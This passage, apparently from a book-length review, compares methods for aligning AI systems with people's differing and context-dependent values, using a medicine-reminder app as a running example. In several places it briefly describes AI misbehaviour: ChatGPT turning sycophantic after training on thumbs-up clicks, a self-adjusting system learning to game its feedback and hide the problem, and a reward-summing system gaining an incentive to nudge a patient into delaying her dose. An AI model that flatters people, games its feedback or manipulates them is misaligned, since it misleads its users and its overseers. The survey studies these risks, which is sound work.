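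The new method did not recover all the differences between people. In the Firefighters world it usually found four groups where there were five sets of weights, and in the car world it found between four and six where there were 14. People with unusual weights therefore get a policy that suits the rest of their group, which is pooling on a smaller scale. The shared reward for comfort also matched people's judgements in only about 75% of comparisons.

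The method also needs a lot of data. Each simulated person gave 300 answers for the Firefighters world and 400 for the car, not counting any questions during training. The median person in Community Alignment made only 67 comparisons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that practical use would require fewer questions. They point out that the existing method may ask people to answer for any combination of weights, whereas theirs asks people only for their own views. They have also tested an earlier version of the framework on real-world data, but only for one-off decisions.

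### Moral theories without a common scale

A weight depends on the scale of the thing it multiplies, as the choice between the city route and the motorway showed. People could in principle agree on a scale for health and privacy, but moral theories may have no common scale. The simplest form of utilitarianism counts harm to people regardless of who causes it. Deontological theories judge acts by rules, and many treat causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. It isn't clear how many lives would have to be saved to balance one broken rule.

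Ecoffet and Lehman point out that adding up the theories' scores, weighted by credence (the degree of belief in each theory), fails in this case. Restating one theory's scores in units a million times smaller would multiply its influence by a million without changing what it recommends. They propose instead that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, and they try two voting methods to achieve this.

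In Nash voting, every theory gets the same budget of votes for a whole episode, and the algorithm multiplies each theory's votes by the credence in that theory. A separate sub-agent for each theory learns how to spend its votes most effectively. Variance voting uses a fixed calculation instead of learned tactics. For each theory, the algorithm takes the score of each action, subtracts the average over the available actions, and divides by the typical spread of that theory's scores. It then multiplies the result by the credence in the theory, adds the results across theories, and picks the action with the highest total.

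The researchers tested Nash voting and variance voting on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one other person. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, even if its lead was tiny and a great many lives were at stake under the other theory. Nash voting almost never chose a compromise. When the agent could push one man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people or do nothing, Nash voting chose to push the man or do nothing. Variance voting chose the compromise of diverting the trolley when the credences were close.

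Variance voting has a different flaw, because adding an option that every theory ranks last can change the agent's choice. Suppose a trolley is heading towards ten people, and the agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. Utilitarianism scores diverting the trolley at −1 and doing nothing at −10, while deontology scores them at −1 and 0. With only these two actions, each theory gives +1 vote to the action it prefers and −1 to the other, so the agent diverts the trolley. Now add a doomsday button, which utilitarianism scores at −300 and deontology at −10. This shrinks the gap between the first two actions to 0.06 votes for utilitarianism, compared with 0.22 for deontology. The agent now does nothing and lets ten people die, and it would need a credence of about 77% in utilitarianism to divert the trolley.

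Nash voting was immune to the doomsday button. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that no voting rule can avoid every such flaw. Unless one theory dictates the result or the rule involves chance, the rule will sometimes let an irrelevant option change the winner, or sometimes choose an action that every theory considers worse than another. (The Borda count behind Bradley-Terry learning has the first flaw as well, as the reminder example showed.)

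Voting therefore solves the problem of units fairly well, but it assumes that every theory deserves the same influence per unit of belief. It probably suits theories better than people. Under variance voting, a computer can calculate what a theory implies for each action, so nobody can exaggerate, whereas a person who knew that a computer would turn her ratings into votes could adjust them. Ecoffet and Lehman also leave open the possibility that a common scale exists but is hard to find. If so, researchers could look for it by asking experts how to act in many different dilemmas.

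### Missing values and disputed meanings

Except in MORAL, the designers decide in advance which values the system can consider. Suppose a patient refuses all reminders because she finds them patronising. The reminder system includes only health and privacy, so it interprets her refusals as a strong concern for privacy. An update then lets the system send reminders through an earpiece, so that only she can hear them. This option scores 0.9 for health and 1.0 for privacy. Whatever weight she puts on privacy, it scores at least as well as sending nothing, so the system starts sending her reminders through the earpiece.

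MORAL reduces this problem because demonstrations can include values that nobody has named, as in the vase example. But an auditor would then struggle to find out what the system values. Harland and colleagues suggest treating repeated failures to satisfy someone as a sign that a goal may be missing. That could work for the patient with the earpiece, though somebody would still have to identify independence as the missing value.

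People may also disagree about what a value requires. Suppose another patient gives health 55% of her weight but rates the neutral prompt's protection of her privacy at only 0.2, instead of 0.7. The named medicine then scores 0.55 for her and the neutral prompt 0.42, so she picks the former. A system that uses the shared score of 0.7 will infer that she gives health at least 64% of her weight, and will protect her privacy too little in other decisions.

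She ranks the three options in the same order as everyone else, so asking her which is more private doesn't reveal the disagreement, but asking her to compare two-day sequences does. By the shared scores, two days of neutral prompts total 1.4 for privacy, more than the 1.0 for one day of the named medicine and one day of nothing. By her scores, the neutral prompts total only 0.4. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask about sequences of actions, so their method could detect this kind of disagreement. Their experiments couldn't show whether such disagreement matters in practice, because all the simulated people used the same scores for each value.

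They defend the assumption that values have a shared meaning by arguing that people's weights can't be compared without one, and they give medicine as a field where one exists. A shared meaning is plausible for a value like safety, which has fairly agreed measures, but much less so for privacy or dignity. For future work, they suggest letting the meaning of values vary between people and the weights vary with the situation.

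### Choosing the weights

Ecoffet and Lehman note that multi-objective methods find the efficient trade-offs but don't determine which one to deploy. The usual answer is to let each person choose, but a patient may find it hard to say whether health should get 60% or 70% of the weight. Designers of health apps also try to avoid burdening users with a series of questions.

Harland and colleagues propose that the system infer each user's weights from their reactions. It would first learn a range of policies for different weights and start new users on a default. After each interaction, it would look for signs of displeasure, such as facial expression or tone of voice, and estimate which goal it had neglected. It would then switch to a policy with slightly different weights, or move step by step along the frontier so that its behaviour doesn't change abruptly. It would keep a profile for each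 user and load it when that person returned.

Harland and colleagues have not tested this proposal, and a system that adjusts its weights to get pleased expressions could learn to flatter people, as ChatGPT did after the thumbs-up update. They acknowledge that a system that reviews itself may learn to exploit its feedback and hide the problem, and they suggest having it explain each change. They also admit that it can correct itself only after it has done something wrong, so it may owe the user an explanation or some form of repair. For example, if a patient's colleagues have already read the name of her medicine, a better choice the next day does little to help her.

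Individual weights work best when each person can have her own policy, as on a phone. But when a robot on a ward of six patients has to decide whether to announce the medicines aloud, switching between profiles doesn't help, because all six hear the same announcement. Somebody has to choose one set of weights for the whole ward.

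## Values that depend on the situation

Even a system with only one patient can't rely on a single set of weights if her priorities change during the day. Suppose she gives health 80% of her weight and privacy 20% when she is at home. At work, where colleagues may see her phone, she gives health 30% and privacy 70%. With the same scores for the three reminders as before, the totals are:

| Option | At home (0.8, 0.2) | At work (0.3, 0.7) | Averaged weights (0.55, 0.45) |
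|---|---|---|---|
| A: names the medicine on the screen | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| B: neutral prompt | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.645 |
| C: sends nothing | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

She is best off with a reminder that names her medicine at home and no reminder at work. A system that averages her weights sends the neutral prompt everywhere, which is best in neither place. If half her reminders fall due in each place, matching the option to the place is worth 0.75 on average, compared with 0.645 for the neutral prompt. Most of the loss occurs at home, where the neutral prompt is worth 0.18 less than the best option, compared with 0.03 less at work.

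This calculation assumes that her weights change between home and work. But she may care about privacy just as much at home and have less need to protect it there, because nobody is around to read the screen. Researchers have built methods on both ideas. Others have proposed that the situation should affect how far a system trusts a moral theory, or determine how it combines the answers of several models, each trained on one value.

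### Weights that change with the context

Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose giving each person a different set of weights in each context. In their formula, slightly rewritten, the worth of option $x$ to person $j$ in context $c$ is

$$A_j(c,x) = \sum_k w_{j,k}(c)\, g_k(x),$$

where $g_k(x)$ is how well the option serves value $k$, and $w_{j,k}(c)$ is the weight that the person gives that value in that context. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and a person's weights add up to 1, so nobody can count a value negatively or disregard all of them. The context affects only the weights. The scores $g_k(x)$ are the same everywhere and for everybody, because the formula assumes that a society agrees on them.

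The architecture has two parts. Everybody shares the first part, which uses an option's features to estimate how well it serves each value. For a car route, it might estimate carbon dioxide emissions from the length and average speed. The second part is separate for each person and turns features of the context, such as whether the person is travelling for business or leisure, into weights for the values.

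The two parts learn from different data. Domain experts compare pairs of options by one value at a time, such as which of two routes is better for the environment. Each person compares pairs of options overall, and the data include the context of each comparison. Training then has to solve one problem inside another:

$$\min_{W}\; \sum_j L_j(W_j, G^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G^* \in \arg\min_{G} L_V(G).$$

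Here $L_V$ measures how badly the shared scores $G$ fit the experts' comparisons, and $L_j$ measures how badly person $j$'s weights, combined with those scores, fit her choices. So the program must first find the scores that best fit the experts' comparisons, and then look for each person's weights.

This order keeps the program from accounting for people's choices in the wrong way. When the patient refuses the named medicine at work, a program that could change the scores and weights together might learn to score naming a medicine as bad for health. The experts' comparisons prevent that, so the program has to fit her choice by adjusting her weights. In practice, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest minimising a single sum, $\sum_j L_j + \lambda L_V$, where a larger $\lambda$ makes the experts' data count for more. If $\lambda$ is too small, the program can fit patients' choices better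 by distorting the scores, which would affect every patient because they all share the same scores.

The weights could also change too easily. If time of day is a context feature, the model might give a patient one set of weights at 9:00 and another at 9:01. The researchers therefore suggest limiting the number of contexts that lead to different weights, for example by grouping similar contexts or using explicit rules. A rule such as "at work, privacy counts for more" would also let the patient check what the system has learned about her.

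Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose this architecture but do not test it. They plan to build it and try it on real data about route choice, and they say it still needs to be extended to sequences of decisions. In their later experiments with simulated societies, they kept each simulated person's weights the same in every situation, so those results don't show whether the architecture works either.

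Simulations provide some evidence that changing the weights can help. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, 2026) describes an agent that infers which goals matter at the moment and revises its estimate when events change them. In simulated queues, mazes and control tasks, it performed better after such a change than agents with fixed weights. The researchers built these changes into the simulations, so the experiments don't show how often people's priorities change in this way, or whether an agent could detect it.

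### Different rewards for adults and children

A chatbot may need to answer the same question differently for an adult and a child. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained one language model to do this with two learned rewards. Both rewards use the same eight features of an answer, including its helpfulness, harmlessness, length and topics, but weight them differently, so the method has much the same structure as the two-part architecture.

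The researchers started with 4,000 demonstration answers, half for each audience. For each audience, they trained a simple classifier that used the eight features to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own answers. The more an answer resembled a demonstration, the higher its reward. As the model improved, they retrained the classifiers on its recent answers.

Excluding ties, a model that had only learned to imitate the demonstrations beat the original model in 79.0% of comparisons. Further training with the two rewards raised the win rate to 85.8%, with gains for both adults (from 71.9% to 80.1%) and children (from 85.8% to 91.5%). When the researchers instead gave helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight for both audiences, the win rate fell to 73.8%.

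This suggests that learning the weights for each audience can work better than fixing them, but the learned rewards also included length and topics, which the fixed reward left out, so the difference may not come from the weights alone. When both methods started from the original model instead, both scored roughly 72%. Another language model wrote the demonstrations and a third judged the answers, so these results don't show what adults or children would prefer. The researchers also told the model which audience it had, whereas a phone has to work out whether its owner is among colleagues.

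### Finding the values that matter in a context

Changing the relative weights of health and privacy doesn't help if the patient is concerned about something else. She may object to a reminder at work because it makes her feel supervised. Somebody has to find out which values matter in a context before a system can learn their weights.

Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021), in *Axies*, developed a method for identifying context-specific values from what people write. They define a context-specific value as one that applies to a particular context and is defined for it. On social media, for example, privacy might mean a person's control over how others collect, process and share information about them, while physical health might not be relevant.

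In their method, a few people read opinions about a subject and write down the values they find, with a name and some keywords for each. A language model represents each opinion as a list of numbers, so a program can measure how similar two opinions are. The program shows each reader the opinion that differs most from those the group has already seen and from the values that reader has already listed. This lets the readers cover a wide range of views without reading everything. Once new opinions stop adding anything, the readers meet and go through their combined list, starting with the most similar pair of values. They merge the two values if both mean the same thing and otherwise clarify the difference.

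Liscio and colleagues tried the method on Dutch citizens' reasons for their views on lifting Covid-19 restrictions (59,461 opinions) and on local energy policy (3,221 opinions). Two groups, each with three researchers, made a list of values for each subject. The Covid lists included mental health and autonomy, and the energy lists included landscape preservation and energy independence. Reading took each researcher a little over an hour per subject, and combining the lists took each group almost two more hours.

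The two groups produced similar but not identical lists. For example, one group listed "economic prosperity" for Covid and the other "economic security". The researchers then had three online workers match each of 100 opinions per subject to the values in each list. Every value in one group's list shared at least some opinions with a value in the other's. This is a fairly weak test of agreement, since two quite different values could apply to the same opinion.

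A follow-up study, *What values should an agent align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer et al., 2022), compared these lists with ten general values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security and tradition. Two graduate students with a background in policymaking judged how useful it would be for a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about each value. For each subject, they rated the values specific to it clearly higher than the general ones. However, online workers found the general values easier to understand than the energy values. One energy value, "distrust", meant that governments and large companies shouldn't be in charge of solving citizens' problems, which few people would guess from its name.

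For the reminder system, a method like this could reveal that patients value independence, which the designers had left out. It wouldn't show how much weight any patient gives it, so it could supply the list of values for a two-part architecture, but the weights would still have to be learned. It also needs a large set of opinions and several hours of work for each context. That seems feasible for "reminders at work" but not for every place a patient might take her phone.

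Automating the reading would help, but some values are still hard for computer models to detect. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) reports how well computer models detect 19 general values in political texts.

Giving the models the whole document instead of a single sentence mainly helped them detect hedonism, tradition and "face" (concern for one's public image). For humility and two other values, the best score was below 0.18 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. A program that reads patients' comments might therefore overlook some values a human reader would notice.

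### Features that matter more or less

A robot arm in a kitchen can pass directly over a cold stove but should keep its distance from a hot one. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue in *Context Matters* that the owner's preference for safety over speed is the same in both cases. The heat changes only how much distance from the stove matters for safety. A system that learned a new reward for each temperature would have to relearn the same preference each time.

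The method therefore learns the effect of context separately from the weights of the features. It starts from basic features that people can understand, such as the distance from the stove, and learns a calibrated version of each. A calibrated feature is a value between 0 and 1, computed from the basic feature and the full state, including the heat of the stove. When the stove is off, every distance should get the same value. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features, and the weights don't depend on the context.

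The system learns a calibrated feature by showing a person two states and asking in which one the robot respects that feature better. If the feature is the distance from a laptop, she might choose a state with an empty coffee mug over one with a full mug close to the laptop. She can also answer that the two are equal, for instance when the question is about a stove that is off in both. The method predicts her answers by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the calibrated values.

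Training minimises the error of these predictions, with answers of "equal" counting ten times as much as the others. These answers are important because they show when a feature has stopped mattering. Without the extra weight, the formula only slightly penalises giving different values to two states that the person called equal. Values one point apart produce an error of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for equal values.

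Once the features are calibrated, the system asks the person the more familiar question of which state they prefer overall, and learns the weights from the answers.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method with simulated people and a simulated robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The context was the heat of the stove plus the weight of the block, the fullness of the cup or the sharpness of the utensil. They compared it with methods that learn a general representation from overall preferences and must also infer the effects of context from them. Their method needed about a tenth as many preference questions to reach the same accuracy. With only five to ten questions, it was up to 15% more accurate.

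The tenfold reduction applies only to the questions about overall preferences. Before those questions, every method was given 100 answers when context affected one feature, or 300 when it affected all three. In the tests with one affected feature, that feature was also specified in advance for the new method. The simulated people judged states by a weighted sum of calibrated features, exactly as the method assumes. The new method's advantage was smaller when context affected all three features.

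In the simulations, the learned features also did not fully capture the case that motivated the method, where distance stops mattering when the stove is off. The researchers attribute this to choosing the questions at random, which left important parts of the range uncovered.

Twelve people then taught the system how the sharpness of a utensil and the heat of a stove should affect the robot's distance from a person and from the stove. After 50 practice questions, each person answered 100 questions per feature. They rated the uncalibrated feature and versions trained on 25, 50 and 100 answers, without knowing which version was which. They rated every calibrated version above the uncalibrated one, and the ratings levelled off after about 50 answers. So people can answer these questions usefully, but the study didn't compare the method with competing methods or test the robot's behaviour in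 a real kitchen.

The participants also disagreed about the effect of context. For the distance from a person, six of the twelve wanted roughly the same pattern, and the other six wanted five different variations of it. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different. This disagreement is a problem for any method that assumes one shared set of scores, including the two-part architecture. Asking each patient 50 questions about every feature would also be difficult in a health app.

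### When changing a feature is the same as changing a weight

Calibrated features with fixed weights fit the patient's two choices as well as changing weights do. Suppose she always weights health at 30% and privacy at 70%. When she is home alone, no option reveals anything to other people, so all three get a privacy score of 1.0. A reminder that names the medicine is then worth $0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0$, the neutral prompt 0.88 and sending nothing 0.70. With the same weights, she chooses the reminder that names the medicine when she is at home and no reminder when she is at work.

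Context may change the weight on a feature or the feature itself, and in some cases these two explanations are mathematically equivalent. If context shrinks the differences in privacy between options to a tenth, a weight of 0.7 has the same effect as a weight of 0.07 on the original differences. No number of choices by one patient could distinguish the two explanations. They differ when context changes the shape of a feature and not just its scale, for example if one metre is far enough from a warm stove but a hot stove requires two.

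The more practical difference is what a system can reuse. With 1,000 patients, ten situations and two values, the system has to learn 10,000 separate trade-offs if each patient's weights vary freely with the situation. If the weights stay fixed and everybody agrees on what each situation exposes, it has to learn only 1,000 trade-offs, plus 60 shared scores for the three options. But the kitchen study suggests that people agree only partly, so the real saving would be smaller.

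### How far to trust a moral theory

A system may also have to act when it can't predict the consequences well. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) argues that the system should then give less credence to theories that depend on such predictions. Its example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. FROBO can save only one of two rooms. The room on the left contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade continues. The room on the right contains an unconscious patient who will die without help.

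A utilitarian calculation favours the insulin if the blockade lasts, but FROBO has little time and computing power, so its forecast may well be wrong. A rule to fight fires wherever someone is in immediate danger favours the patient and doesn't depend on the forecast. Szabo and Modgil therefore give each theory a reliability score for each action, from just above 0 to 1. They multiply this score by the theory's initial credence and rescale the results to add up to 1.

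Suppose the initial credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. For the left room, utilitarianism has a reliability of 0.1 and deontology 1. Multiplying each credence by the theory's reliability gives $0.06$ and $0.4$, which rescale to about 0.13 and 0.87. For the right room, both theories are fully reliable, so the credences remain 0.6 and 0.4. A more cautious version takes the smaller of the reliability and the initial credence instead of their product, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 for the left room after rescaling.

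To choose a room, FROBO multiplies each theory's score for an action by the theory's credence for that action and adds the results. In the researchers' example, utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and deontology scores them 0 and 3. The cautious version gives the left room a total of 0.2 and the right room 1.2, so FROBO saves the patient. It would make the same choice with the original credences, which give totals of 0.6 and 1.2. If deontology scored the right room 1 instead of 3, the adjustment would change the decision, because the left and right rooms would get 0.6 and 0.4 before the adjustment and 0.2 and 0.4 after it.

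Other features of a situation can be reasons to trust a rule less, such as an emergency that the rule's writers didn't foresee. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park wasn't written with ambulances in mind.

Credences that differ between actions have a surprising consequence. The weak Pareto principle says that if every theory prefers one action to another, the combined ranking should too. Szabo and Modgil prove that their method can violate it, and give an example with two forms of utilitarianism:

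| | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Act utilitarianism calculates the consequences of each action. Two-level utilitarianism applies rules where it has them and calculates consequences otherwise. Its rule for the right room remains reliable, but all the other evaluations depend on FROBO's poor forecasts. Both theories rank the left room higher, yet FROBO goes to the right one.

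Szabo and Modgil see this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within every group reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, men had a higher admission rate overall, although by Szabo and Modgil's account women had the higher rate in each department. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Similarly, the theory that gives low scores has the higher credence for the left room, while the one that gives high scores has the higher credence for the right room. The researchers conclude that the violation is acceptable and that methods that ignore context are too limited.

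The comparison with Berkeley seems to support the opposite conclusion. The overall rates there were misleading because they mixed departments, and the rates within departments were more informative. Here, that would mean trusting the comparisons within each theory, which both favour the left room.

The result also depends on where a theory's scale starts. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores makes them 1 and 0. The theory still prefers the left room by one point, but the totals are now 1 and 0, and FROBO goes left. If the credences were the same for both actions, subtracting 3 would lower both totals equally and could not change the choice. The rescaling is also a problem. Both theories are equally unreliable about the left room, so the rescaling returns their credences to 0.6 and 0.4, as if the forecasts were perfect.

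A system should rely less on predictions it can't make well, but the formula for applying this principle is much less convincing than the principle itself. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people reason this way or that machines should, and they have not tested the formula on either.

### Combining the answers of several models

*Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (Dognin, Rios and colleagues, 2024) describes an IBM system that uses five copies of a chatbot, each trained by reinforcement learning on one value: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. All five answer a user's question, and another model combines their answers according to the user's moral profile, a list of how strongly the user holds each value.

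The training raised the share of answers that followed the intended value from 74.7% to 96.7% for care and from 85.2% to 92.4% for fairness. But the researchers measured this with the same classifiers that had supplied the rewards, a weakness this evaluation shares with OpenAI's A/B test.

*ComVas*, a paper by Padhi, Dognin and colleagues demonstrating the system, compares the complete system's answers with reference answers from a collection of questions with moral annotations. The comparison uses ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases two texts share. The system scored higher than the original chatbot and two versions of Llama 2, another language model. However, the scale on the paper's chart ends at 0.14, where 1 would mean a complete match. Shared wording is also a poor measure of shared values, since adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its advice while barely changing the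 score.

The combining model also had the advantage of training on about 91,000 examples from the same collection. When the researchers gave the five answers to Llama 2 without this training, it scored lowest of all. The system's lead may therefore come mostly from learning the style of the reference answers, not from the five value-specific models.

In one example from the demonstration, a user writes that his girlfriend has threatened to kill herself if he leaves her, and he selects care and fairness as his values. The answer from the model trained on care includes a warning to always take such threats seriously. The combined answer omits this warning, which is the most important advice, and instead recommends respecting her right to make decisions about her own life and considering a therapist or mediator.

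The "context" in the researchers' formula is the user's moral profile, so the system they call contextual accounts for differences between people, which weights for each user already cover. It would respond to a change of situation only if the user changed her profile, as the demonstration lets her do for each session.

Choosing between specialists can also miss a good compromise. A model trained only on health would name the medicine, and one trained only on privacy would send nothing. A patient who gives the two values equal weight would be better off with the neutral prompt, which neither specialist would suggest. It is worth 0.65 to her, compared with 0.50 for each of the other options. A model that combines written answers could produce a compromise, but it would have to learn how to do so.

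### A visitor at home

Suppose a neighbour is visiting the patient when her next dose falls due. So far the system has seen her choose the named medicine at home, where she was alone, and no reminder at work, where she was with colleagues. The methods can now lead to different reminders:

| Method | What it needs to know beforehand | Reminder during the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that change with the context | Agreed scores for each option, relevant features of the context, her choices in several contexts | Names the medicine, if it treats every moment at home alike |
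| Calibrated features | Named features, how context affects each one, her fixed weights | Sends nothing |
| Adjusted credences | Each theory's scores, initial credences, how reliable each theory is here | Sends the neutral prompt |
| Value-specific models | A model for each value, a profile from the user | Names the medicine, if her profile still favours health |

With changing weights, the system applies her home weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Receiving the number of people nearby could help, but the system couldn't tell from her past choices whether place or company had made the difference, because the two always changed together. With calibrated features, it could already have asked her whether a named medicine is more private when she is alone or when a neighbour is present. Her fixed weights of 0.3 and 0.7 then favour sending nothing.

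Under some further assumptions, adjusting the credences favours the neutral prompt. Suppose one theory scores the options by their predicted effect on health, giving 1 to naming the medicine, 0.6 to the neutral prompt and 0 to sending nothing. The other theory, a rule against revealing medical details in company, gives −0.5 to naming the medicine and 0 to the other options. With credences of 0.6 in the health theory and 0.4 in the rule, naming the medicine scores 0.40 overall and the neutral prompt 0.36. But if the phone can't predict how she will react with a neighbour watching, the health theory may have a reliability of only 0.1 for every option. The adjusted credences are then 0.13 and 0.87, and the neutral prompt scores highest at 0.08, compared with 0 for sending nothing and −0.30 for naming the medicine.

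Her choices during the visit and in an empty office would both be informative. In the empty office, she should still want no reminder if her weights depend on the place, but she should want to see the name of the medicine if her concern is who can see the screen. A system that only records her usual routine may never observe either situation.

The system could also ask the patient for her reasons. Szabo and Modgil imagine an assistant that plans a holiday for a woman called Sally. When it reminds her that she has previously preferred hotels that offer good value for money, she replies that sustainability matters more this time because she will spend very little time in the hotel. From her reply, the assistant can learn both what has changed and when the same change should apply again. Similarly, if the patient said "nobody can see it here", the system would learn more than it would from another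 choice she made at home. Szabo and Modgil have not built such an assistant, and people can be wrong about their own reasons, so it would still be worth checking the patient's answer against what she chooses in the empty office.

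## Social norms and roles in place of preferences

When the patient says that nobody can see her phone at home, she gives a reason for wanting one reminder over another. The methods described so far would use that reason to infer her preferences and then try to satisfy them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target, however finely developers model them. They think an AI system should meet the standards of its social role, as people expect a nurse to. A good nurse finds out what her patients want, but she also keeps their confidences and refuses some requests.

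The argument has three premises: people construct their preferences from values and reasons, some values have no common scale, and the choices that developers collect are mostly judgements about quality.

### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a preference can represent a habit of choosing one option, liking it more, or a considered judgement that it is better. None of these includes the person's reason, which matters when a new option appears. For example, the patient who refused reminders did so because they were patronising, and then got them through an earpiece.

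People who favour weighted values can reply that health and privacy are reasons, so their methods already include them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree. In their model, a person evaluates the options by each value, weighs the values against each other where she can, and decides. They mention multi-objective reinforcement learning as one way to build this. But they doubt that a value is a simple feature of an option. To judge whether an action is helpful, someone has to estimate what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. A privacy score of 0.7 for the neutral prompt summarises a similar judgement, which somebody has to make again when the situation changes.

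One person's preferences can also conflict. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, so it is unclear which layer should count. The patient may want silence this morning, regular doses this month, and less dependence on her phone in the long run. More data about her choices would describe these layers better but would not show which one the app should serve.

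### Values without a common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, which is different from finding them equally good. If she found them equally good, a small resettlement grant from the second country would make her prefer to move, but she may well be just as torn with the grant as without it.

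No single score can represent this. If the two options have equal scores and the grant adds anything to the second, the second must now score higher. The Bradley-Terry model can only treat her as indifferent or as slightly in favour of one option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had gaps of this kind in their preferences.

This premise counts less against methods that keep a separate reward for each value, and it matters little for small decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people readily trade quality against cost when they buy groceries, and that a single reward can work well there. But they think an assistant that advises someone about emigration should help her understand her options and leave the choice to her, without pretending to know which is better.

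Adding up rewards from different situations also assumes a common scale. In the earlier example with changing weights, the best reminder was worth 0.80 to the patient at home and 0.70 at work. A system that maximises the sum over all her reminders gains 0.10 each time a dose moves from work to home, so it has an incentive to persuade her to delay her lunchtime dose until the evening. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training systems to do their best within each context while having no preference between sequences of contexts, but they say nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

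### What annotators judge

The contractors who compared clips of a simulated robot were judging which one showed a better attempt at the task, not which one they would rather watch. Developers similarly ask people comparing chatbot answers which one is more helpful or less harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. Someone who dislikes poetry can still tell which of two poems fits the request better.

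On this view, reinforcement learning from human feedback already trains systems towards standards, and people's choices are evidence about what those standards require. This affects whom developers should ask. If most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, their answers are a good guide to what users enjoy, but they leave out the writers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. For judgements about harm, they suggest asking those it would affect most, who also tend to know more about it.

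This premise describes paid annotators with written instructions quite well. It fits a thumbs-up click much less well, because nobody tells a ChatGPT user which standard to apply. A developer who mixes the two kinds of data gets no clean measure of either quality or what people like.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system with a narrow task should meet the standards for that task, and that a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, allows her values to change, and refuses to help her harm others. It still has to learn each user's preferences, but this is separate from learning how to help.

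The earlier methods disagreed about which reminder to send during the neighbour's visit. A pharmacist who delivered the medicine during that visit wouldn't need to know how the patient weighs health against privacy. He would avoid naming the medicine in front of a guest unless she had told him that she didn't mind. If the app follows the same standard, it sends the neutral prompt. The drawback is that patients who would happily let the neighbour know have to say so first.

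Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people a system affects negotiate its standards. They think this is easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome. Drivers, for example, follow the same rules of the road despite having very different ideas of a good life. The approach also doesn't depend on any developer being unusually benevolent.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several replies to the objection that people can't agree. Designers could use standards that the parties *would* agree on if they negotiated. Each group could run its own system if that system hardly affects outsiders. If it does affect them, people still have reason to agree on at least minimum safety standards. The first reply is the weakest, because in practice the developer would imagine the agreement. Separate systems would suit patients with their own phones but not the six patients who share a ward and a robot.

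### Appropriateness and social sanction

People mostly follow role standards without negotiating them. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, try to explain how. They borrow a story from the philosopher Peter Railton about Martha, who gets stuck in Dallas overnight and stays with an old friend. In the morning Martha helps herself to food from the fridge. She reads short stories rather than open the diaries on the bedroom shelf, although the diaries would interest her more and her friend would probably never find out. In Tokyo, where she also knows someone, she wouldn't be sure whether even calling would be polite.

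Leibo and colleagues define a sanction as anything people say or do to convey social approval or disapproval. A behaviour is a norm when people in a large group, strangers included, customarily approve of it or disapprove of its opposite. Some norms are explicit, such as laws, while others are implicit and nobody can state them exactly, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. What is appropriate depends on the situation, the culture and people's roles. For example, a man may joke critically about his own father, but a friend who agrees too heartily gives offence.

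Leibo and colleagues oppose a single standard for all AI systems. They imagine a phone with a technical support app and a comedy writing app that both run on the same language model. A user who opens the comedy app accepts jokes that would be out of place in the support app. A model that has to be acceptable everywhere tends to sound like a customer service representative and pleases nobody. Leibo and colleagues would let communities adjust their own systems through sanctions, within outer limits set by companies and governments. Community members would approve or disapprove of what the system does, or of each other's behaviour where the system can observe it.

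They also reject the idea that people who disagree share a hidden goal. In their view, societies hold together because courts, customs and other institutions settle conflicts between people who continue to disagree. This supports Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' focus on rules, but many of the rules come from habit and precedent, not from fair negotiation.

Training on sanctions can teach a model to flatter its users. A thumbs-down is a sanction, and ChatGPT became sycophantic when OpenAI trained it on such clicks. Leibo and colleagues' account suggests why. They note that norms depend on enforcement by third parties, but the clicks came only from the person who had just received the answer. A third party, such as a colleague who reads the name of a medicine on somebody else's phone, has no way to rate the answer.

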